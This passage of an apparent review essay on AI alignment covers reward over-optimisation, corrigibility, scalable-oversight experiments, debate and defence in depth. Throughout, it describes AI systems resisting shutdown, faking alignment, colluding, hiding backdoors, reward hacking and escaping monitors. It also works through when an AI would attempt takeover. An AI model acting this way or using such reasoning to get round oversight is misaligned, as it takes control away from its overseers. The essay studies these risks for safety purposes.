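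*Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns errors that make optimisation useless, but optimisation can also do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases. Optimisation remains useful if the true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then lowers the true value.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, because real errors probably depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which answers' true values are normally distributed. The proxy scores unusually good or bad answers exactly, but has a large, normally distributed error on middling ones. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the answers with extremely high proxy scores are middling ones with large positive errors, so under hard optimisation the expected true value returns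 to the average.

Dependence of this kind may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, the rewards mostly appeared to have light tails, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, very little for a KL divergence of more than 13. If errors in such models have light tails, the true scores must have fallen for another reason, possibly that answers with undeservedly high rewards tend to be bad, for example because they are far too long. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible.

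*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption of independence. It reports that with light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect, but a heavy-tailed error can cause over-optimisation. The first claim seems to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, so it probably holds only for some kinds of dependence. Developers should therefore check whether high-error answers are also bad answers, rather than rely on the shape of the tail alone.

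### How much optimisation a reward can bear

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make penalties and reward models more robust, or to calculate how far developers can safely optimise. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under a KL penalty, the true score rose with the proxy at first and then fell. A Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers, kept the two scores moving together more consistently. This fits the theory, since a model exploits a heavy tail by making rare answers more common.

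Another approach is to correct the reward. A reward model may overestimate answers unlike any in its training data, and optimisation then favours those answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a reward model designed to give cautious scores. Language models trained on it needed no KL penalty, whereas those trained on the ordinary reward did much worse without one.

Developers can also optimise in stages, periodically collecting new human ratings and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that if α and β stay the same, splitting the training into *k* stages adds β*d* log *k* to the final true score. Going from one stage to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty, so the first few updates matter most. This prediction relies on simplifying assumptions, and they did not test it.

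*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests periodically resetting the reference model for the KL penalty while keeping the same reward model. This reached about the same proxy reward as one long stage with a weaker penalty, but a significantly higher true reward. The theory of optimal policies gave no reason to expect this difference, so the true reward seems to depend on how the policy is trained as well as on which policy is optimal.

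The most precise recent result concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward developers can gain from *M* comparisons if they limit the KL divergence to *K*. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If a prompt makes a share *p* of all answers relevant, the gain is at most

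σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The first limit arises because a model that stays close to the original can't choose the best answers often enough to gain much. The second arises because the comparisons contain no information about answers that appear in none of them, so developers can do no better than choose the best of the compared answers, however cleverly they use the data.

The maximum gain depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*, so it grows very slowly with more data. Doubling it requires raising *M* to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to about a trillion. The formula also suggests that the optimisation budget, *K*, should grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of *M*, since a smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

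Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true score when the labels were accurate, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxies, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers have not yet tested the prediction with human preferences or with actual policy training.

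Limiting optimisation can lead to good outcomes as well as prevent bad ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies goals that judge an AI by outcomes instead of by its actions. Under its assumptions, virtually every such goal leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe, but the right limit on the AI's capabilities produces valuable outcomes. The difficulty is finding that limit and keeping to it as systems become more capable.

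### Whether a nearly corrigible system corrects itself

The results about learned rewards mostly treat the AI as something people have to correct from outside. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that an AI could help correct its own faults. His argument relies on the AI being corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They warn that rational agents have reasons to resist correction by default, because an agent that lets people change its goals will usually be less successful at achieving its current goals.

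*A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a post by the researcher Wei Dai, sets out Christiano's argument. An AI with slightly distorted values will prefer to build successors with the same distorted values, so the error persists or grows. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what those are. It knows that the overseer would want it to be more corrigible, so it helps remove its remaining faults. Christiano compares this to a basin of attraction, the region from which a ball rolls down to the same low point. If the basin is broad, developers don't need to get the AI's corrigibility exactly right at the start.

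A simple model shows what this requires. If each round of correction removes a share *c* of an error *e* and introduces a new error *a*, then

next error = (1 − *c*)*e* + *a*

If each round of correction removes half of the error and adds one unit, the error settles at two units, whatever its starting size. But the AI's faults can make correction less effective each time, to the point where each round increases the error. If the error grows by 10% per round, it is more than 100 times as large after 50 rounds.

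Christiano's argument depends on the AI still wanting to accept correction despite its error. An AI that misjudges how its overseer likes reports written can be corrected, but one that is mistaken about what counts as a genuine correction might resist the change that would fix it, just as a faulty software update can disable the program that installs updates. One kind of error may also grow while the others shrink. This doesn't refute the argument, since people may notice the growing error and stop it, but it means that improvement on average is not enough.

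The overseer must also be able to recognise the faults. According to the post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, the basin is essentially an abstract description of engineers testing a system, understanding its problems and designing fixes. On this reading, an AI's willingness to be corrected only keeps it from interfering with that work. It doesn't guarantee that the engineers will find and understand the problems.

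Dai has also argued that people's own values may go wrong in unfamiliar situations, or under the influence of persuasive AI systems. An AI that followed its overseer ever more closely would then follow the overseer's mistakes too, so the basin could exist and still lead to the wrong values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI with nearly right values would produce a nearly good future. He argues that human value is fragile because it has many parts, and losing just one could make the future almost worthless. In his best-known example, an AI that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single excellent experience.

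This argument is an informal one, similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and it needs similar premises: the goal omits something important, the AI optimises without limit, and nobody corrects it. The argument is strong if those premises hold, but weaker for a goal that contains every important value with slightly wrong weights, as the town water example shows. Christiano agrees that distorted values tend to persist, and for that reason prefers corrigibility to giving an AI a complete set of values. The disagreement with him is mainly about whether corrigibility itself can survive being only approximately right.

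The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the fragility argument tends to count other humans as misaligned too, since their values also differ slightly from one's own and few people would trust anyone else to reshape the universe according to theirs. Many people would find this conclusion hard to accept. One can accept it anyway, or take it as a sign that the danger lies more in unlimited, uncorrected optimisation than in small differences in values. The second reading seems more useful for comparing safety methods, because developers can limit and correct optimisation but probably can't eliminate every difference in values.

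Very little evidence exists to settle the dispute about corrigibility. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms proposes training AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, because any other goal gives them a reason to resist shutdown. He has set out the theory, but essentially nobody has followed it up with training runs, benchmarks or experimental papers. A useful experiment would make a model slightly less corrigible in several ways and measure whether repeated correction with the model's help shrinks or enlarges each fault.

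### A criterion for approximately right goals

A method that gives an AI an approximately right goal is promising if something limits the harm its errors can do, or if people can correct the errors faster than optimisation enlarges them. It is hopeless under strong optimisation if the errors grow with optimisation and no known change would limit or correct them. The size of the initial error is a poor predictor of the harm it will do. The town lost half a point when the farms were given ten times too much weight, while a small reward for preparation gave Marklund and colleagues' imaginary AI the worst possible score.

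Developers can test for growing errors by optimising to several levels and checking each result with a held-out test. If the true score keeps rising with the proxy, that is a good sign for the range they tested. If the true score levels off or falls, they can stop earlier, collect more data or improve the reward, and then repeat the test. They should also look for new errors after each correction, because a problem may disappear from the original test and return in another form.

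A method can be partially effective at one strength of optimisation and fail at a higher one. For example, a reward model that improves answers when it picks the best of 100 may make them worse when it picks the best of a million. Developers who plan to optimise harder than they have tested need a reason to expect the errors to stay limited, such as a guaranteed minimum for whatever the goal leaves out.

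## What happens to a method as AI systems become more capable

A method that works on today's AI systems may fail on stronger ones, even if no attacker has studied it. A monitor that catches one model's clumsy attempts to hide a fault in a program may miss a subtler attempt by the model's successor. The dispute over whether imperfect methods are worth much is mainly about such failures.

### Armstrong's argument against imperfect methods

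The researcher Stuart Armstrong has set out the case that imperfect methods are almost worthless, which he presents as the conventional view. It starts from the premise that almost any powerful AI would doom humanity, whatever its goal, unless something constrained it. Armstrong compares alignment to a dam and the AI's power to the water rising behind it. The argument then has five steps:

1. Suppose method A keeps an AI system safe in environment E. The environment includes the system's physical surroundings, its knowledge and its capabilities.
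2. As the system becomes more capable, it enters an environment E′ in which A no longer constrains it.
3. Developers may find a better method, A′, that works in E′, but there is probably another environment, E″, in which A′ fails. Only an almost perfect method would avoid this.
4. Adding a second imperfect method helps little, because most systems that can defeat each method can also defeat the two together.
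5. Imperfect methods therefore never add up to an almost perfect one, and there is no point in developing them.

To illustrate the fourth step, Armstrong imagines an AI whose goal captures only part of human flourishing and which can communicate with people only through text. Most AIs clever enough to exploit the gaps in the goal and escape the text-only restriction could do both.

According to the second step, a method will fail at some unspecified level of capability. A method that will work for three more generations of AI is well worth having if developers use the time to find a replacement. The fourth step depends on the same skills defeating both methods, which is probably true of some pairs and false of others.

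Armstrong thinks the argument doesn't apply to methods that manage the transition from one environment to the next. Such a method turns A into A′ as conditions change, rather than working everywhere. An imperfect transition method might handle the millionth change as well as the first. Similarly, simple diagrams can demonstrate Bayes' theorem, which also holds in very complicated cases.

Two transition methods might also succeed together where each would fail alone. Suppose an AI has learned that a good thing for two beings is worth twice as much as the same thing for one, and that a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Neither principle alone can settle whether two humans' happiness is worth more than 19 times one dog's, but together they imply that it is worth 20 times as much.

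Armstrong claims only that this approach may require less perfection, not that it is necessary or even useful. He adds that the transition method must be part of how the AI learns, because the AI would try to manipulate a separate program that detected changes.

Even this lower standard may be hard to meet if people can't undo a failed transition. If each transition independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is about 37%, and through a million, almost zero. An imperfect transition method is much more useful when people can notice a bad transition and try again.

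### Partial alignment and the one irreversible failure

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that people will not get a second try at the transition that matters most. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, because designers who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. Yudkowsky has written elsewhere that he would settle for a powerful AI that performed a vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

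They still expect a partly aligned AI to cause a catastrophe. In their view, an AI could act well 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good future. For example, it might behave well only while people can switch it off, and so pass every test.

Another part of the supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why testing can't remove this danger. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist being aligned. "After" begins when it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align an AI Before, and the alignment must hold After, in conditions they could never thoroughly test.

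Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers can learn a lot from weak systems. But they expect many critical differences between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one powerful enough to cause irreversible harm. Researchers would have to deal with all of those differences in advance, which would be very hard even in a mature field. Yudkowsky and Soares compare current AI research to alchemy, because developers train systems whose workings they don't understand.

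They also say their argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Slow progress would allow more time for work on weak systems, but developers would still have to use their methods on a dangerous system for the first time. That system might not be far beyond human ability.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* rejects the premise of a sharp divide between Before and After. It argues that AI systems will surpass people in different skills at different times, and that people who use AI will meanwhile get better at defending themselves and at researching how to control it. It concludes that lessons from existing systems, especially those in real use, will carry over. The essay also calls the two-period view "anti empirical", because its supporters could dismiss any success with current systems as evidence from Before.

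In a comment on the same essay, a reader defended the divide. An AI with a 10% chance of taking over might make an attempt, and people could learn of the danger if it failed. But the reader argued that an AI with about a 95% chance would still be in a significantly new environment, however gradually it got there.

If progress is gradual, each system resembles the one before it, which is a good reason to expect many methods to keep working for a while. But gradual progress doesn't show that an AI will behave the same way once it can take over as it did when it couldn't. Researchers can test related questions, such as whether a method developed on one model still works on its successor when the successor has a new opportunity to misbehave. If the method still works, that would be some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though the test could not reproduce the situation that worries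 them most, in which an AI can take over.

### Systems whose goals need not be perfect

Carlsmith denies that an AI's goals must be good enough to survive extreme optimisation. He accepts for the sake of argument that human value is fragile, as Yudkowsky holds, and that current training methods can't produce exactly the right goals. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions safely, rather than an AI they would trust to reshape the universe. He thinks they should start with systems of intermediate capability that can help make the next generation safe.

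This requires an AI that rejects certain actions, whatever the consequences. An AI that refuses to lie in this way wouldn't tell one lie now to prevent five later. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject resisting shutdown and seizing power in a similar way. Their reasons for refusing could be strange by human standards, as long as they refused in every dangerous situation they actually met. He compares them to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough for practical use.

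Carlsmith also disputes the assumption that taking over would have almost no downside for an AI. If that were true, even a slight desire for power could be enough to make the AI try. But if people restrict what an AI can do, an attempt may fail, and the AI has to weigh that risk as well as any reluctance to break the rules.

Two imperfect safeguards could work together, as in the following example. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed one at −50 and obedience at 0. One safeguard, training that makes the AI reluctant to disobey, takes 20 points off the value of any attempt. The other, a set of restrictions, lowers its chance of success from 95% to 40%.

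| Safeguards | Expected value of attempting a takeover | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | Attempts it |
| Reluctance only | 72.5 | Attempts it |
| Restrictions only | 10 | Attempts it |
| Both | −10 | Obeys |

Each safeguard fails alone, but the AI obeys when both are in place. This is a counterexample to the fourth step of Armstrong's argument, at least for an AI that the restrictions still affect. An AI capable enough to raise its chance of success back to 95% would attempt a takeover despite its reluctance.

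Carlsmith concedes that some useful AI systems will have to pursue long-term results, and that they may find a harmful route their rules don't cover. He also concedes that an AI might pretend to be aligned, that even one that isn't pretending has to behave well the first time it meets a truly dangerous opportunity, and that strange motives make its behaviour harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and thinks anyone who has to should quickly move to a safer arrangement. (He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking only for himself.) His reply is therefore a good argument for using imperfect methods on systems of intermediate capability, but a much weaker one for relying on them indefinitely.

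### Low and high stakes

Christiano distinguishes between low and high stakes. A situation is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so developers can collect new examples and retrain the AI before its mistakes add up to serious harm. In a 2022 interview with the podcast AXRP, the researcher Daniel Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two main parts: dealing with the difficulty of oversight and avoiding catastrophes.

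Christiano gives the low-stakes aim a mathematical form. Let *ρ* be the largest difference that any one decision can make, *T* the total number of decisions, and *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the AI on the results. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with using an aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

*ρk*√*T*

If the constant and *ρ* are both 1 and *k* is 10, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The AI may perform badly whenever conditions change, but retraining keeps the average loss small. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, *ρ* would be so large that the limit would guarantee nothing.

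Known results guarantee such a limit for convex training problems, which are simpler than those of neural networks. Christiano argues less formally that neural networks should behave similarly. He also assumes that the developers can measure well enough how each decision turned out.

Under Christiano's distinction, a method used in a low-stakes setting doesn't have to work in E′ as soon as the AI enters it, because the method can fail at first and recover. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument is about high-stakes failures. But their argument is no reason to abandon an imperfect method for uses in which people can still correct the errors.

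*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed searching for examples that make a model fail and training the model on them, with the aim of avoiding the worst failures in high-stakes settings rather than improving average performance. This lets developers correct failures before release, but only those their search finds.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that AI systems could do great damage through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Retraining can't correct an error that nobody recognises, so safety depends heavily on how well people, or AI systems they trust, can supervise a more capable AI.

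### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen. Language models played four games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to stop it.

They expressed the results as Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If the overseer's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

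1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model had a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and two scores for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues expected a model's score in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when more ability no longer helped. They compared these curves with the data to see how much a gain in general ability improved each side's play.

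In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent who is eliminating them one at a time. Debate is the safety method of the same name, played over three rounds. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for hidden faults. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
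|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helped judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helped both sides, but villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Helped both sides, but the model hiding the fault more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helped monitors but hardly helped the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is in general ability. Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate got only about 3% of the way from chance to perfect judgement. The trends were also less consistent than the table suggests. On one of the four sets of debate questions, greater ability hardly helped the judges.

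The percentages are extrapolations, because no two of the models tested were 400 points apart in general score (the range was 1,103 to 1,377). Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond this range and assumed that neither side's performance would level off. They ran most of the tests between February and April 2025, and the most capable model was a version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. They also instructed the models to evade oversight, so the results may not apply to an AI that has its own reasons for doing so.

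In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts ahead but gains less from greater ability than its opponents do, which is worrying. However, stronger models were better only at making hidden faults that worked. Reviewers found working faults about as often whichever model wrote them. The opponents' advantage may therefore stop growing once nearly all their faults work, unless later models also learn to hide them better.

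### Supervising in several steps

The percentages in the table were calculated for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to supervise a still stronger one. Of the processes in these experiments, nested oversight is the closest to Armstrong's transition methods. Every step must succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success together and look for the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

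Suppose each additional point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in an oversight game, whichever side it plays, and the overseer has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If a trusted model directly supervises a system 800 points more capable, the two sides are evenly matched and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 400 points raises the overall success rate to 83%, since each step succeeds about 91% of the time and both must succeed. Five steps give the highest success rate, 88%. With more than five, the additional chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

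If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, one step succeeds about 1% of the time and two steps only 0.8%. Dividing a difficult task into more steps can therefore lower the chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that every later step may inherit a hidden fault in the first model people trust.

### New evidence from 2026

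Work on debate from 2026 suggests that the gap in general ability is too crude a measure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that proposed the answer.

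Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In one successful pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the problems and the judge only 12.5%. A large gap can therefore make debate more useful if the stronger model uses its extra ability to make criticisms the judge can check, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. These results don't contradict the 2025 estimates, because Elasky and colleagues measured the benefit of debate over a one-sided argument rather than its success at a fixed gap.

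In one study that used debate only to assess answers, most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead found that a weakened judge, whose decisions trained another model, did better with each added turn. With an extra rebuttal, its results nearly matched those of a stronger judge without the extra rebuttal. The findings may differ because the second study used debate in training, where small errors can accumulate.

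It also matters whether the judge is a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges using the same debater, after measuring each judge's accuracy on the topic. Debate led human judges to correct their judgements but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. Engels and colleagues used only AI judges, so their estimates may be a poor guide to how well people would do.

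For methods other than oversight, developers may want to know how much more effort a stronger model requires. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, describes the effort needed to bring one risk below a fixed level as

*aN*^α

Here *N* is the model's size or capability, and *a* and α are constants for one risk, method and test. If the safety budget grows in proportion to *N*, the task becomes relatively easier when α is below 1 and harder when it is above 1. With an α of 0.6, for example, a tenfold increase in size requires about four times the effort.

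Canale estimated α for several risks, after publicly committing to a plan for the analysis:

| Risk | Models | Estimate of α |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on text classifiers | Pythia | 0.60 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 |
| Risky stated dispositions | Same Qwen2.5 models | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Same Qwen2.5 models | 0.89, but too uncertain to tell whether it is below 1 |

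These figures are fairly encouraging, but effort grew faster among the larger Qwen models than the average across all sizes. Canale also planted a backdoor in the models. Training removed it after 128 to 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived safety training in four of the five sizes when the trainer didn't. These are early measurements by one researcher, who used one training method for each risk and makes no claim about the most capable models.

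Canale also shows why forecasts based on small models can be too optimistic. Suppose that at first one risk requires 90 units of effort and has an α of 0.5, while another requires 10 units and has an α of 1.5. Total effort initially grows with an α of about 0.6, and extending that trend to a model 100 times the size gives a forecast of about 1,600 units. The two risks would actually require 900 and 10,000 units, a total nearly seven times the forecast. The risk whose required effort grows fastest eventually takes up most of the total, even if it is barely noticeable in tests on small models.

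### When the better method today is worse tomorrow

The Elo formula shows how two methods can swap ranks. Suppose a developer can check an AI's programs for hidden faults in two ways. With inspection, a trusted model reads each program without help. With cross-examination, the trusted model is first given a critic's objections. Inspection has a 500-point advantage over the current AI, so it misses 5% of the faults, while cross-examination has a 300-point advantage and misses 15%.

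In an example with invented numbers, the AI and the trusted model each gain 200 points of general ability per generation. With inspection, as in Backdoor Code, the AI's score in the game rises by 240 points and the trusted model's by only 40, so inspection's advantage shrinks by 200 points. With cross-examination, the AI's score rises by 60 points and the trusted model's by 160, so the advantage grows by 100 points.

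| Generation of AI | Faults missed by inspection | Faults missed by cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5% | 15% |
| Next | 15% | 9% |
| Second | 36% | 5% |
| Third | 64% | 3% |

Inspection fails a third as often as cross-examination today, but it is the worse choice for the next generation. The developer could not learn this by testing only the current AI. They would also have to try both methods on several older models and compare the trends, either of which may level off.

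The result also depends on the trusted model improving. If the developer keeps using the current one, inspection will miss 18% of faults in the next generation and cross-examination will miss 20%. Cross-examination then does better only in the generation after that, when it misses 26% and inspection misses 47%. A method whose main strength is making good use of a better overseer loses much of its value if the overseer stays the same.

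If the stakes are low, the developer can use inspection now and switch to cross-examination when inspection's results get worse. If a missed fault in the next generation could cause irreversible harm, the developer has to switch before seeing one, and should start work on cross-examination while its failure rate is still higher than inspection's. If a single missed fault were enough to cause a catastrophe, neither method would be adequate on these numbers, since even the better one would miss 9% of faults in the next generation.

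## Combining methods that may fail together

If neither of two methods is reliable enough alone, a developer can use both. In the last example, inspection misses 15% of the hidden faults in the next generation's programs and cross-examination misses 9%. If the two methods fail independently, only about 1.4% of faults will get past both. But both rely on the same trusted model, so a fault that this model can't understand will probably get past both. In the worst case, inspection misses everything that cross-examination misses, and 9% of faults get through.

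Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a core principle of risk management, and developers increasingly combine safety training with input filters, output filters and other monitors. How much this helps depends largely on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases.

### The arithmetic of several safeguards

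Dung and Mai compare one method that fails 1% of the time with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the developer could remove nine without losing any protection.

Most combinations lie somewhere in between. If two safeguards fail in shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same cases, the share in which both fail is

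*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here φ is the correlation between two safeguards' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each safeguard fails in 10% of cases, both fail in 1% of cases when φ is 0. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 nearly triples that to 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

False alarms add up differently, because any one safeguard can block a harmless request. If ten filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they will block almost 10%.

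### What a method adds to those already in place

A method's marginal value is the risk it removes when added to existing safeguards. Suppose a developer's current safeguard misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the developer can add only one more safeguard.

| Candidate | Requests it misses alone | Requests that both safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| A, which misses only requests that the current safeguard also misses | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
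| B, which fails independently of the current safeguard | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |

Candidate A is four times as reliable alone, but B is the better addition because it lowers the overall failure rate by eight percentage points, compared with five for A. A method that caught only the 100 requests that the current safeguard misses would be better still, even though it would miss the other 900.

A ranking by marginal value holds only for a particular set of already installed safeguards. Once the developer has installed B, another method that misses the same requests adds nothing, even if it scored well before. Petri and plain chat, by contrast, complement each other in audits.

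Marginal value is also harder to measure than a failure rate. Marginal value can be measured only on requests that the existing safeguards miss, so a test of 1,000 requests gives the developer in this example just 100 useful ones. The better the existing safeguards are, the larger the test has to be.

### Common causes of failure

Several alarms give little extra protection if they all depend on one power supply. Engineers who design nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines a common cause failure as an event in which several components fail for a shared reason, and dates the first guidance on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of reactor safety.

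The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for them. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables every component at once, while the rest are independent. If each of *n* components fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ

The table applies this to safety methods that each fail 10% of the time, with a β of 10%.

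| Number of methods | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1.00% |

The second method reduces the risk a great deal, the third reduces it a little, and the next seven together reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Adding more methods of this kind can never bring the risk below 1%, but halving β would halve that limit. A developer who already has three such methods should therefore look for what they have in common before adding a fourth.

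PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the documentation for a reliability program, calls this model the most basic of its kind because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also covers more detailed models, including one with separate probabilities for the failure of two, three or more components. The main difficulty for AI is finding a value for β. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from records of past failures, but AI developers have few such records and their systems change every few months.

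### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design, and reasoned about which conditions would make each one fail. Four of these are RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate. A fifth is representation engineering, which finds the patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

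The other two would replace much of today's training. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train those systems to reproduce the combined result.

In the table, ✗ means the technique has the failure mode, a dash means it does not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider this unclear.

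| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the safety tax | – | – | – | ? | – | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI becomes extremely capable or advances in sudden jumps | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | – | – |
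| AI systems collude with one another | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ |
| **Number of failure modes** | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 (1 unclear) | 2 | 1 (2 unclear) | 2 |

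The fifth condition refers to emergent misalignment. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, language models that had learned to write insecure code began to behave badly in many unrelated areas.

The three cheap techniques (RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) have nearly the same failure modes. By these ratings, adding the other two would not protect a developer who already uses RLHF against any more failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk.

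The table may slightly overstate the overlap, because its second row combines two conditions. In their explanations, Dung and Mai expect RLHF to fail when AI systems become so capable that people can't judge their work, whatever the speed of progress. They expect AI feedback to fail when one generation is far more capable than the last, which leaves the AI evaluator too weak to judge the new one. If steady progress took AI systems beyond what people can judge, AI feedback might still work after RLHF had failed.

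Counting failure modes is a poor way to rank the techniques, because it treats likely and unlikely conditions as equally important. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models start pretending to be aligned early in training, and an independent 10% chance of each of the other conditions. Then there is a 55% chance that at least one of representation engineering's two failure modes occurs, but only a 41% chance that at least one of debate's five does (assuming that developers are willing to pay for debate).

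The count also depends on how finely the list divides the conditions, and it doesn't show how well a technique works when none of them occurs. In the table, representation engineering is never worse than RLHF and is better in three rows. But RLHF also teaches models to follow instructions, so developers could hardly replace it. Honesty steering, a form of representation engineering, was the least successful tool in AuditBench, though investigators used it there to find faults rather than to correct them.

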